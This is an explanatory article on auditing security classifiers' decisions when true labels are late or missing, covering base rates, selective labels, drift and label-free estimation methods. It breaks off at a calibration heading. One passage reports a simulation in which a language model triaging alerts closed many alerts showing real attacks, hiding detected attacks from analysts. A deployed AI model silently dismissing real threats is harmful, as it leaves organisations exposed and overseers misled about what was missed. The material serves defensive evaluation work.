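# Auditing a security classifier's decisions when the true labels are late or missing

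## Why a security classifier's decisions must be judged before the truth is known

A security classifier is a program that sorts files, network connections, logins or alerts into malicious and benign. Organisations use these programs because there are far too many items for people to review, and they act on the verdicts immediately by blocking a file, closing an alert or passing it to an analyst. They usually learn whether a verdict was right only after an investigation, days or months later, and in many cases they never find out. Anyone who wants to check the classifier in the meantime has to rely on its score, its input data and the outcomes of similar past cases.

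### Alerts, scores and thresholds

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's systems for attacks and respond to them. Its detection tools raise an alert when a rule or model matches, and most alerts lead to no further action. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which first-tier analysts sort the incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the serious ones, and a third tier hunts for hidden attackers and does the forensic work. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the logs of one SOC, at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a team of nine received 115.6 million network alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022, about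 87,000 a day. They sorted the 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 onwards by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of them, or 0.01%, and failed attacks caused another 27%. A further 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule correctly matched activity that the organisation knew about and accepted. The researchers could not establish a cause for the remaining 24%.

For each case in such a stream, a classifier returns a class and a score. The score, often between 0 and 1, is higher when the case looks more malicious to the model, though 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance. A threshold turns the score into an action. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system used at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many client organisations. The model estimates how likely an analyst would be to open an investigation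 into an alert. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the system closes the alert before any analyst sees it. Otherwise the alert joins the queue, ranked by score. Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, the system closed 61% of them. A higher threshold would have closed more alerts but missed more real incidents. Payment companies often use two thresholds (Deng, 2026, *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*). They approve cases below the lower one, block cases above the upper one, and send the rest to a person.

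The classifier can raise a false alarm or miss an attack, and these errors do very different amounts of harm. A false alarm that goes to an analyst takes some of that analyst's time. If the system blocks automatically, the false alarm stops legitimate work. Botacin and Gomes note in *Towards more realistic evaluations* that antivirus customers who lose legitimate software tend to remove the antivirus product, which is why the industry accepts false-alarm rates of 1% at most. False alarms also make real ones easier to overlook. Yang and colleagues recall that alerts fired before the data breach at the retailer Target, but the SOC missed them.

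The harm from a missed attack depends on what the attacker does before being stopped. One night in November 2021, an attacker entered a database server at the supercomputing centre through an account that had no password. The break-in raised no alert. Within minutes the attacker had downloaded files and begun using the server to scan and guess passwords elsewhere. An analyst took about three and a half hours to notice and cut the server off. That was fast compared with the 241 days organisations needed to identify and contain a breach in an IBM report cited by *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats some triage errors as more harmful than others, so counting errors is not enough.

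### A day of 100,000 events

Attacks are rare, which can make even a good classifier's results surprising. Suppose a SOC screens 100,000 events a day and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 0.1%. The classifier detects 95% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the benign ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with any others.

| | Alert raised | Event closed | Total |
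|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The precision, or share of alerts that are true, is 95 / (95 + 999), or 8.7%. Even with this fairly good classifier, more than nine in ten alerts are false alarms. Taking "95% detection" to mean that 95% of alerts are real is what the security literature, following Stefan Axelsson, calls the base-rate fallacy. The supercomputing centre's figure of 0.01% shows that a real SOC can be a much more extreme case than this invented one.

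Overall accuracy does not help either. The classifier in the table labels 98,996 of 100,000 events correctly, or 99.0%. A program that closed every event would be correct 99.9% of the time but catch no attacks.

The column of closed events matters most for an audit. It holds 98,906 cases, of which 5 are attacks, roughly one in 20,000. There are too many cases to read them all, and the attacks look no different on the surface from the rest.

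### Where labels come from, and how late

A label is the verdict that the organisation takes as true for a case, and somebody has to produce it. At the supercomputing centre, the SOC detected 66% of the successful attacks on the day they began, but working out what had happened took 53 days on average for the 28 attacks with usable dates, and 253 days for the slowest. These figures describe attacks that the SOC eventually found. Of 11 successful attacks in the years covered by the alert logs, 4 had raised no network alert, so a team that looked only at its alerts would have had no case to label for those 4.

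Researchers commonly label files using the verdicts of antivirus engines, which often give a new sample a generic verdict and revise it as their makers write better signatures. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) reports that these labels may not settle until 20 or 30 days after a threat appears, so a classifier that disagrees with the antivirus consensus on the first day may turn out to have been right. Card fraud labels are also late, because banks learn the truth when customers report charges they did not make, days or weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the interval between decision and label the "blind period".

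Labels can also be wrong. According to operational figures in *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, second-tier analysts working under time pressure recognise 85–90% of true attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. An audit that compares a classifier with analysts' verdicts inherits those errors.

Queues add to the delay. Botacin and Gomes cite a figure of around 80 queries a day for what the human analysts of antivirus companies can handle, and the companies also have too few automated sandboxes to run the millions of suspicious files that arrive. To measure the harm from this delay, Botacin and Gomes took DREBIN, a collection of Android apps, sorted it by first appearance and fed it to a classifier in 250 steps ("epochs") of 500 apps each, keeping only configurations with false alarms under 1%. A monitoring program compared the classifier's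 verdicts with the true labels as they arrived and triggered retraining when the two diverged. Their measure, "exposure", counts a missed malicious app once for every epoch in which it stays undetected, so an app missed for 30 epochs counts 30 times as much as an app missed for only one.

Most experiments in the field assume that every true label is available at once. Botacin and Gomes used that assumption as their baseline, then reduced the share of incoming apps that the queue could process. When the queue could process half of them, the effect was equivalent to a label delay of 51 epochs, a fifth of the run. When it could process only a tenth, the equivalent delay exceeded 100 epochs. In the worst settings, exposure reached 175% of the baseline, the basis for the paper's claim that attackers can have up to 75% more opportunity than in the usual experimental setting.

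The detailed results qualify that headline result, because choosing the wrong cases to label did as much damage as having hardly any capacity to label them. With room for only 10 apps per epoch and every app sent to the queue, exposure was 172% of the baseline. With room for all 500, but only apps classified with less than 60% confidence sent to the queue, it was 173%. The second setup had practically no congestion, but only about five apps per epoch met the confidence rule, so the classifier received almost no corrections and its confident mistakes went uncorrected.

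The same study tried provisional labels, which a second, better-trained classifier supplies until the true ones arrive. The paper describes the benefit in three ways that are not equivalent. The abstract reports that detection loss fell to 30% of its original value, the introduction that exposure fell by about 30%, and the conclusion that the loss was 30% instead of 70%. The individual results fit the introduction's more modest claim better. With room for 10 apps and everything queued, provisional labels reduced exposure from 172% of the baseline to 143%, which leaves more than half of the excess. With room for 200, exposure was slightly worse with provisional labels (122%) than without them (114%). These results come from a simulation in which retraining takes no time and epochs correspond to no fixed number of days, since antivirus companies have not published their actual delays. The direction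 of the effect is believable, but its size in any given SOC is unknown.

### Labels for some cases only

Late labels eventually arrive, but many cases never get an investigated label, and the classifier's output helps determine which ones. Turcotte and colleagues report that at Sophos, an alert that nobody places in an investigation is "immediately labelled as benign". The label records that nobody looked further. It is usually correct, because most alerts are harmless, but an uninvestigated alert would get the same label if it were the first sign of a break-in.

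Labels exist only for some cases because earlier decisions determined which cases anyone investigated. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give bail and medicine as examples. A court can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge released them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that evaluation is difficult because the data come from the decision system that one is trying to improve.

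In the worked example, suppose that analysts investigate all 1,094 alerts, judge every one correctly, and leave the closed events alone. Their files then contain 95 attacks, all flagged by the classifier, so its measured detection rate is 100%. The true rate is 95%. If the classifier had caught only 50 attacks and missed 50, the measured rate would still have been 100%, because missed attacks never enter the files. Precision is unaffected, since it depends only on the alerts, which analysts did investigate. The investigated cases can therefore be used to estimate how common false alarms are, but not how many attacks the classifier missed, which is the more serious error.

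Sophos's figures show how much the choice of cases can change a simple statistic. Its six-month dataset held 1,202,868 alerts, and analysts placed 161,886 of them (13%) in investigations. After Turcotte and colleagues removed the alerts that their own system had closed, to keep the model from learning from its own output, the share was 34%.

Reweighting the labelled cases to resemble the full population often fails to correct for missing labels, because analysts act on information that never reaches the database, such as a phone call to the administrator who was running a test that morning. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that if unrecorded information influenced both the decision to investigate and the true outcome, labelled and unlabelled cases differ even when their recorded features are identical. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the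 standard corrections can fail even when the database is complete. For example, if a threshold in a SOC closes every alert of some type, there are no labelled alerts of that type to reweight.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a simulation in which a language model triaged security alerts. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown events from a real attack. As a result, between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared from the queue entirely. The experimenters could count these errors because they had planted the attacks. A live SOC without further checks would have recorded each wrongly closed alert as benign. Sophos avoids this by having people review a sample of the alerts that its system would have closed, and its reported miss rate of 1.36% comes from that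 sample. Human review of randomly chosen cases is the main remedy for selective labels.

### When the past stops being a guide

Late labels are a problem mainly because of drift, meaning change over time. Without drift, last quarter's error rate would still be a good estimate for this quarter. Drift can affect the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between inputs and labels, and these changes differ in how much a team can notice before any labels arrive.

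Inputs drift when, for example, a company moves its staff to a new remote-access service and logins start to come from unfamiliar addresses. A login with given characteristics is as dangerous as before, but the classifier now receives many logins unlike those in its training data. This change is visible in the inputs.

The base rate changes when an attack campaign begins or ends. If the malicious events in the worked example rise from 100 to 1,000 a day, the same classifier, with its detection rate still at 95% and its false-positive rate at 1%, produces 950 true alarms and 990 false ones, and its precision rises from 8.7% to 49%. If they fall to 10, precision drops below 1%. The team can see the number of alerts change, but can't tell why from the number alone. Alerts peaked at the supercomputing centre in early 2022 partly because outsiders were scanning for a newly disclosed flaw in the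 Log4j software, and partly because of the centre's own logging systems.

Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Turcotte and colleagues mention a source address whose alerts are malicious while an attacker is briefly using it and benign at other times. The recorded features can be the same in both periods even though the correct label differs. Solozobov classes concept drift as the only kind of drift that cannot be observed without labels, and in a test on about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift, monitoring without labels detected the changes in inputs but missed the concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Attackers have good reason to cause concept drift by making malicious activity look like ordinary activity.

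### Three questions that an audit can ask

People who ask whether a classifier's decision was "reliable" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

They may want to know whether a particular decision is right. An alert in the worked example is either one of the 95 true alerts or one of the 999 false ones, and they can tell which only from that alert's own label, if the label is reliable.

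People reviewing a decision may want to know how often similar decisions are right. The answer is a rate, such as 8.7%, that depends on which decisions count as similar. Alerts with very high scores might be real half the time and alerts from one noisy rule almost never, yet a single alert can belong to both groups. Nearly every result an audit can produce without labels is a rate for a group, even when it is displayed beside a single alert. Estimating that rate also requires evidence that is recent and plentiful enough. Deng stresses that a fraud score may rank cases well and still not justify automation, and proves that no procedure can guarantee the present error rate without some assumption about the labels still to come.

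Or they may want to know whether the record is good enough to reconstruct the decision later. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) separates this from whether the decision was correct, which is useful because a team can check its records today without any labels. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, requires that a later reader who has only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see the limits of what it licenses, re-derive it (or see why that is impossible) and challenge it. For a classifier, this would mean keeping at least the model version, the input as the model received it, the score and the threshold then in force. A record can meet these requirements even if the decision was wrong. Brandes also requires the record to be true, and warns that automatic checks on its format cannot establish that.

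The records needed to check an alert may also be gone by the time its label arrives. To keep its alert volume down, the supercomputing centre's monitoring tool merges many scans by one attacker into a single alert and drops the list of machines scanned. Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 7.5 million of 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the missing targets from the centre's raw connection logs, which the SOC deletes after two years because of their size. If an attack is discovered in the third year, the SOC may no longer be able to tell which machines the original alert was about.

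## What can and cannot be established about a decision without its label

An audit without labels applies error rates measured on past cases to present ones. Unlabelled data alone cannot justify doing this, however much of it there is. Every method relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same since the labelled cases, so an auditor needs to know which assumption a given figure depends on and how that assumption can fail.

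### Two worlds with the same data

Deng proves the central negative result for payment fraud, but the argument applies to any classifier. Suppose a procedure lets the classifier act without review on some current events whose labels are still missing. The procedure uses only what the team knows at that moment: the inputs and scores of all events so far, the list of events the team chose to check, and the labels that have arrived. Deng's Proposition 1 states that if nothing restricts how the missing labels relate to the known data, the error rate among the automated decisions could be 0% or 100%, and the team would see the same data in both cases. So no procedure that automates any decisions can guarantee that its current error rate is below 1%, or even below 99%.

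The proof takes any process that could have produced the observed data and that leads the procedure to automate some events, and extends it in two ways. In the harmless world, every automated decision still waiting for its label is correct, and in the attack world, every one of them is wrong. The two worlds are otherwise identical, so the procedure receives the same data and makes the same decisions in both. If it guarantees any error rate below 100% on these decisions, the guarantee is false in the attack world. Statisticians call such an error rate non-identifiable because different values of it fit the observable data equally well.

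Suppose a classifier closed 1,000 alerts last night about a backup account copying files to a storage server, all with the same recorded inputs and the same score of 0.02. In the harmless world, the account was running its scheduled backup and all 1,000 alerts are benign. In the attack world, an intruder took over the account yesterday and is using it to gather files for theft, so all 1,000 are malicious. The fields the classifier reads have the same values in both worlds, so anything computed from them is also the same, including the average score, a comparison with last month's inputs and a second model's verdict. A randomized procedure cannot distinguish the worlds either, since one that approves the batch with a probability of 30% does so in both. Worlds with 1, 10 or 500 attacks among the 1,000 fit the data just as well.

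The proof holds only if the labels of these events are missing. If an analyst investigates one of the 1,000 alerts and reaches the right verdict, the two worlds no longer look the same, though distinguishing 0 attacks from 10 would take far more than one investigation. The proof also does not assume that past alerts are evidence about present ones. Even if 5,000 earlier alerts of the same kind were all benign, an attack rate of 100% last night still counts as possible.

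A backup account is nearly always just making backups, and the proposition is consistent with that. It concerns guarantees, which must hold in every world that fits the data, and it assigns no particular probability to the attack world. A team may decide that the attack world is unlikely enough to ignore, but its reason must come from something other than the unlabelled data.

Deng points out that guarantees become possible again once something is known about how the world changes, such as a limit on how quickly the error rate can rise. For example, randomly checked cases might be 20 days old on average and have an error rate of 0.5%. If the rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the present rate is at most 0.7%, plus an allowance for sampling error. Someone has to choose the daily limit, and Deng stresses that it cannot be worked out from changes in the current scores.

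A team can calculate a range for the detection rate without assuming anything about the missing labels. Dervovic and Cashmore (2025), in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, fill in every missing label first in the classifier's favour and then against it. In the worked example of 100,000 events, with 95 confirmed attacks and 98,906 closed events that nobody read, this gives a detection rate between 0.1% and 100%. They found such ranges too wide to be useful even when only 10% to 30% of the labels were missing. By comparison, analysts at Sophos had left 87% of alerts out of any investigation.

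### Why no estimator works under every kind of change

Deng's result concerns guarantees for automated decisions, while an earlier theorem covers the more modest aim of estimating a classifier's accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) suppose that the auditor has perfect knowledge of past inputs and labels and of present inputs. They prove that the auditor can work out an arbitrary classifier's present accuracy only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about how the data has changed, determines the probability that each present input is malicious.

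To see why, suppose that two versions of those probabilities, A and B, remain possible. Consider a classifier that answers "benign" wherever A gives a higher probability of malice than B does, and "malicious" wherever A gives a lower one. Its error rate is higher under A than under B, and the auditor cannot tell from the available data which version is true. So no single method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of change. The theorem is about arbitrary classifiers. For a particular classifier, the differences between A and B might cancel out, but the auditor could not know whether they did.

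The worked example shows how much can depend on the choice of assumption. On a normal day, the classifier raises 1,094 alerts, of which 95 are real, and misses 5 attacks. One day it raises 1,940 alerts. One possible explanation is that the mix of inputs has changed, but an alert is as likely to be real as before. Another is that this is the attack campaign described earlier, with 1,000 attacks a day, and that attacks and benign events each look the same as before.

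| | An alert is as likely to be real as before | Attacks and benign events look as before |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 168 | 950 |
| False alarms | 1,772 | 990 |
| Missed attacks | 5 | 50 |
| All attacks | 173 | 1,000 |

Both columns are consistent with everything the team has seen, but they differ tenfold in the number of missed attacks. A method that is right under one column's assumption is therefore wrong under the other's. The left column has fewer missed attacks but more total errors, so a team that watched only overall accuracy would worry about the less dangerous day.

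Letting a classifier give less definite answers does not fully make up for missing labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that return a set of plausible classes instead of a single one. The set must include the right class at a chosen rate, such as 95%, for each class separately. The paper constructs two populations with identical inputs. In one, a certain class occurs only among inputs where the classifier recognises it easily. In the other, it also occurs among inputs where the classifier scores it as implausible. Without labels, a rule cannot distinguish the two populations. To be reliable in both, it must often include that class for the difficult inputs, which makes its sets needlessly large in the population where the class never occurs there. With two classes, the larger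 set is "benign or malicious", and a person has to look at the case. More unlabelled data would show how common the difficult inputs are, but not which class they belong to.

Han and colleagues add that their result does not rule out guarantees without labels when the kind of change is known. The other two results do not rule them out either.

### Reweighting past cases

One common assumption is that the inputs have changed but their relation to the labels has not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Let then(x) be the share of past events with input x and now(x) the share of present ones. Garg and colleagues give the standard estimate, in words:

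present error rate = average, over labelled past cases, of [now(x) / then(x)] × [1 if the verdict was wrong, 0 if it was right]

If logins from a new remote-access service have become three times as common, each past case of that kind counts three times. Reweighting does not work where there are no labelled past cases, as with alert types that a threshold always closes.

The assumption can also fail because of a fault in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tests reweighting on a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel. It compares the estimated F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate in one number between 0 and 1, with the true one. When the simulation added more inactive users to represent a real change in behaviour, reweighting was off by 0.01 and assuming no change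 was off by 0.12. When a simulated broken database join set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, reweighting was off by 0.16 and assuming no change was off by 0.09. Many users with zero recorded activity were in fact active, but reweighting gave them the high cancellation risk of people who had stopped listening.

The study did not involve security data, but SOCs have the same kind of fault. For example, a log collector that drops half its records makes busy machines look idle. This is a reason to check the data pipeline before interpreting a change in inputs. Leest and colleagues also tried a method that assumes the opposite, that only the recording had changed. It was off by 0.05 for the broken join and by 0.41 for the real change in behaviour.

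### Estimating the base rate

The right column of the table above instead assumes label shift, in which only the base rate changes and each class looks the same as before. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which more people fall ill but the symptoms stay the same. The error rate is again a weighted average over past cases, but each case's weight is now its class's present share of events divided by that class's past share.

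The present shares are unknown, but the classifier's output can reveal them. Alerts come from detected attacks and from false alarms, which gives

base rate = (alert rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

For the day with 1,940 alerts, the estimate is (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 1%. Under the same assumption, a team can also adjust an individual score to a new base rate.

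When attacks are rare, a small error in the assumed false-positive rate greatly changes the formula's estimate. On the normal day with 1,094 alerts and 100 attacks, the true false-positive rate is 1%. If the team assumes 0.9%, it will estimate 206 attacks, and if it assumes 1.1%, it will estimate minus 6. The formula also needs the true detection rate, which the team cannot get from investigated alerts alone.

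New attack techniques are a deeper problem. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) states that the inputs within each class must have the same distribution as before. Popordanoska and colleagues also require that no new classes appear. A larger wave of a familiar phishing campaign may satisfy both conditions. An intruder with a new method changes the distribution of malicious inputs, and the estimate may then miss the attacks that matter most.

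### Averaging the model's confidence

If scores are calibrated, a team can average them to estimate an error rate. A thousand closed events that each scored 0.02 should contain about 20 attacks. To estimate overall accuracy, the team takes the score of each flagged event and one minus the score of each closed event, and averages the results.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on monitoring safety classifiers, proves that the average equals the rate of correct verdicts if the scores are calibrated on current traffic. It states that this result holds "within calibration, not through drift". *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) lists the absence of concept drift as a separate assumption and warns that the method may underestimate changes in performance when drift occurs. The method is therefore least reliable during drift, which is when a team most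 needs it. For the 1,000 alerts about the backup account, it predicts 20 attacks whether all of the alerts are harmless or all of them are attacks.

Garg and colleagues measured the size of such errors on image collections. They calibrated each model on familiar data, then compared its average confidence with its true accuracy on changed data. When the new images showed subtypes absent from training, average confidence differed from true accuracy by 22 to 30 percentage points. Their own method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of past cases below it equals the past error rate, then uses the share of present cases below it to estimate the present error rate. Its estimates were off by 7 to 18 points on the same unfamiliar subtypes, and by 0.4 to 5.8 points on most of the other image and text collections. A new malware family is at least loosely comparable to an unfamiliar subtype,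 so a SOC cannot count on the smaller errors.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that confidence-based estimates work less well on imbalanced medical images, where neural networks have biased confidence for the rare classes. It fits separate calibration parameters for each class to reduce this bias. Attacks are also rare in the worked example. The 98,906 closed events contain 5 attacks, so their average score should be about 0.00005. If the average is too high by 0.001, the team will expect about 99 more attacks than there are.

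### Inferring error rates from agreement

Several detectors that examine the same events offer another source of evidence. The usual assumption is conditional independence: among attacks, whether one detector misses an event tells nothing about whether another misses it, and the same holds for false alarms among benign events. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) writes this as

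Pr(A and B both raise an alert | attack) = Pr(A raises an alert | attack) × Pr(B raises an alert | attack)

with matching equations for the other combinations of verdicts and for benign events. It suggests that detectors come close to independence when they have different designs or use separate sources of information.

With three such detectors, one can calculate the error rates from the verdicts alone. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) expresses the frequency of each of the eight possible verdict patterns in terms of the base rate and each detector's accuracy on each class. If b is the base rate, d1, d2 and d3 are the detection rates, and f1, f2 and f3 are the false-positive rates, then all three detectors raise an alert on a share b·d1·d2·d3 + (1 − b)·f1·f2·f3 of events. The eight frequencies add up to one, so seven of them are independent, which matches the seven unknowns. Swapping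 the two classes gives a second solution that fits equally well, so one must also assume that the detectors are better than guessing. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so four times as many events halve it.

The independence has to hold within each class. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) points out that a published solution by Platanios and colleagues mistakenly multiplies the detectors' overall error rates. Suppose half of all files are malware, and two detectors each miss 40% of it but never raise a false alarm. Each is wrong on 20% of files, so multiplying the overall rates implies that both are wrong on 4%. If their errors are independent within the malware class, both miss 16% of the malware, which is 8% of all files.

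The main evidence from security comes from malware scanning. Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, used the verdicts of 47 antivirus engines on 9.4 million files from the scanning service VirusTotal. They treated the majority verdict as a provisional label, estimated each engine's error rates against it, and corrected for the expected errors of the vote. The estimated false-positive rate of the Kaspersky engine was 18.7% when they used all 47 engines and 5.8% when they used only four popular ones.

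Du and colleagues regard the figure from 47 engines as close to the truth. That conclusion is sound if the engines err independently, as they did in the simulated data used to test the method, but real engines may not. Du and colleagues removed two engines because each shared a vendor with another, but acknowledge that the rest may still be correlated. If an engine recognises new malware before the others, the majority vote counts its correct verdicts as false alarms. Without outside labels, nobody can tell how much of the 18.7% is real error.

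Without the assumption that detectors err independently, there are too many unknowns. For 13 classifiers, *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts 8,191 individual and joint error rates, so it assumes independence. A fourth detector allows a partial check of that assumption. In the experiments in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), different groups of three detectors gave consistent answers when error correlations were small and conflicting answers when they were large. Conflicting answers are a useful warning, but agreement does not prove independence. For example, if every detector treats the backup account as trusted, they all close the 1,000 alerts in both worlds.

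### From a group to a single decision

When a SOC screen shows "2% likely to be malicious" beside an alert, the number means that about 2% of some group of similar cases are malicious. Popordanoska and colleagues similarly explain an 80% chance of flu as 80 cases among 100 patients with similar symptoms. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) makes the grouping explicit by sorting cases into bins and counting the positives in each, with weights if the inputs have changed.

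Someone has to choose which group of past alerts to compare a new alert with, and different choices give different correct attack rates. Suppose that 1,000 past alerts scored 0.02 and 20 of them were attacks. Half of the alerts came from a noisy scanning rule and included no attacks, while the other half came from a rule about remote logins and included all 20. A new remote-login alert with the same score belongs both to the full group, which has a 2% attack rate, and to the remote-login group, which has a 4% rate. Grouping by time of day or account type as well would produce further rates. Narrower groups resemble the new alert more closely but contain fewer labelled examples, so their rates are less certain. If a group contains 50 benign cases and no attacks, an attack rate of almost 6% is still compatible with the data at the 95% confidence level.

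Even an accurate rate for a well-chosen group of alerts cannot show that a particular alert is harmless. If 4% of remote-login alerts are attacks, closing them all is correct for 96% of them but misses every attack. Han and colleagues warn that good average reliability can hide complete failure on one class, as with the program that closes every event. A group rate can still justify a policy for handling such alerts, including closing them all, if the team accepts the expected losses.

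### A test on card fraud, and why imitation matters

Solozobov's test of monitoring without labels used 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The data covered 182 days, divided into six windows of 30 days. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first window and monitored it over the other five. Three signals could be measured without labels: changes in the model's scores, in its uncertainty, and in 52 input features. A formula combined these signals with the age and completeness of the available labels into a "sufficiency" score between 0 and 1. Solozobov counted a change as detected if this score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the change.

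| Artificial change | How Solozobov made it | Windows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Added increasing noise to three features | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and labels | Added noise and flipped 3% to 30% of labels | 5 of 5 |
| Labels only | Relabelled a growing share of fraud as legitimate | 0 of 5 |

When only the labels changed, the monitoring score ended at 0.294, the same as with no artificial change. A version of the score calculated with the true labels fell to 0.008. The monitors could not have detected the change, because they used inputs and scores that the experiment left untouched. The result therefore illustrates the two-world argument but adds no independent evidence for it.

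Detection was perfect in the other two tests, but Solozobov compared each altered window with an unaltered copy of itself, which a working team would not have. An alarm also did not necessarily mean that performance had suffered. In the first window with noisy inputs, the monitors detected the change, but the model's F1 score was 0.179, compared with 0.178 without noise.

A separate simulation covered blind periods of 30 to 180 days. Without drift, the sufficiency score fell from 0.510 on day 30 to 0.418 on day 60 and 0.040 on day 180. With concept drift, it was 0.242 on day 60. Solozobov set the decay rates in the simulation, so these scores show how a chosen rule discounts old evidence, not how fast real evidence loses its value.

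The study also used only one dataset, which came from outside security operations, and only three of the seven kinds of monitoring that Solozobov proposes. Changing the labels altered the base rate too, so this was not a pure case of concept drift. The change also ran in the opposite direction to most attacks, because it relabelled recorded fraud as legitimate purchases, whereas an attacker tries to make fraud look legitimate. The monitors would also have missed the reverse change if the inputs had stayed the same.

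In many fields, people's habits rarely change in a way that leaves all the recorded inputs as they were. Attackers, however, deliberately try to keep those inputs unchanged. Solozobov describes fraudsters who copy the statistical profile of legitimate transactions. An intruder in a company network can log in with a stolen password during office hours and use the administrators' own tools. Some researchers try to detect concept drift from the number of cases near the model's decision boundary or from disagreement between two models. Solozobov objects that these signals appear only if the change affects the models' behaviour, which a careful attacker can avoid.

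Attackers rarely imitate a legitimate backup perfectly. They have to match it only in the recorded fields, so a team may be able to tell the two apart by recording something new, such as which program started the backup. Attackers can learn to imitate that too, though doing so may slow them down or limit what they can steal. A period of unchanged inputs and steady scores is therefore weak evidence that a SOC's classifier still works.

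Each claim in the left column of the following table is legitimate only under the condition beside it.

| An audit may claim | Assumption it needs | It may not claim |
|---|---|---|
| This week's inputs or scores differ from last quarter's | The systems recorded both periods in the same way | That the classifier has become worse, or that it still works if nothing differs |
| The present error rate is about x, from reweighted past cases | The relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, and labelled cases cover all present kinds of input | That the estimate holds for a new attack technique or after a logging fault |
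| About n attacks occurred this week, from the number of alerts | Each class looks as it did before, and the detection and false-positive rates are accurate | Which events were the attacks, or that no new type of attack occurred |
| The closed alerts contain about n attacks, from their average score | The scores are calibrated on current closed alerts | That the scores themselves show that they are still calibrated |
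| Each detector has certain error rates, from patterns of agreement | The detectors err independently within each class and do better than guessing | That a unanimous verdict is correct |
| About x% of similar past cases were malicious | The labelled cases represent the chosen group | That this particular alert is benign or malicious |
| The present error rate is at most x | Random checks have produced labels, and a stated limit applies to how fast errors can have increased since | That unlabelled data established the limit |

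## Scoring a decision from the model's confidence and from known cases

A reliability score is a number given to each decision that is meant to be lower when the decision is more likely to be wrong. A team can use it to sort thousands of decisions so that analysts look at the doubtful ones first. The two kinds of score that take the least work to compute are available as soon as the classifier makes a decision. One summarises the classifier's output, and the other compares the new case with past cases whose labels the team already has.

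### Confidence, margin and entropy

Most classifiers return a probability for each class, and these probabilities add up to 1. Three common scores summarise them:

confidence = largest class probability

margin = largest class probability − second largest class probability

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), with one term for each class

High confidence, a wide margin, and low entropy suggest a reliable verdict. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely.

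Suppose a classifier gives a login a probability of 0.70 of being benign, 0.25 of involving a stolen password and 0.05 of being part of a password-guessing attack. The verdict is "benign", with a confidence of 0.70, a margin of 0.45 and an entropy of 1.08 bits. A second login has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. Its confidence is the same, but its wider margin (0.55) suggests a safer verdict, while its higher entropy (1.18 bits) suggests a less safe one.

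If the only classes are benign and malicious, the three scores put cases in the same order, so a team can use any of them. An event with a 0.02 probability of being malicious has a confidence of 0.98, a margin of 0.96 and an entropy of 0.14 bits. However, security classifiers often use a threshold other than 0.5. If a SOC raises an alert at 0.2, an event at 0.3 gets the verdict "malicious" even though "benign" is more probable, at 0.7. The team should then measure how far the event's probability of being malicious is from the threshold in use.

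These scores require only the model's output and almost no computation. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a paper on image classification, notes that large comparisons keep finding simple confidence scores hard to beat when the classifiers are well trained.

In security, the main weakness of confidence scores is that they are unreliable on new kinds of attack. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *CADE* that class probabilities measure relative fit. A file that belongs to neither class A nor class B may still resemble A much more than B, and since the probabilities must add up to 1, A gets nearly all of the probability. The classifier then gives a wrong verdict with high confidence, and a team that reviews the least confident cases never reaches it.

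### Calibration

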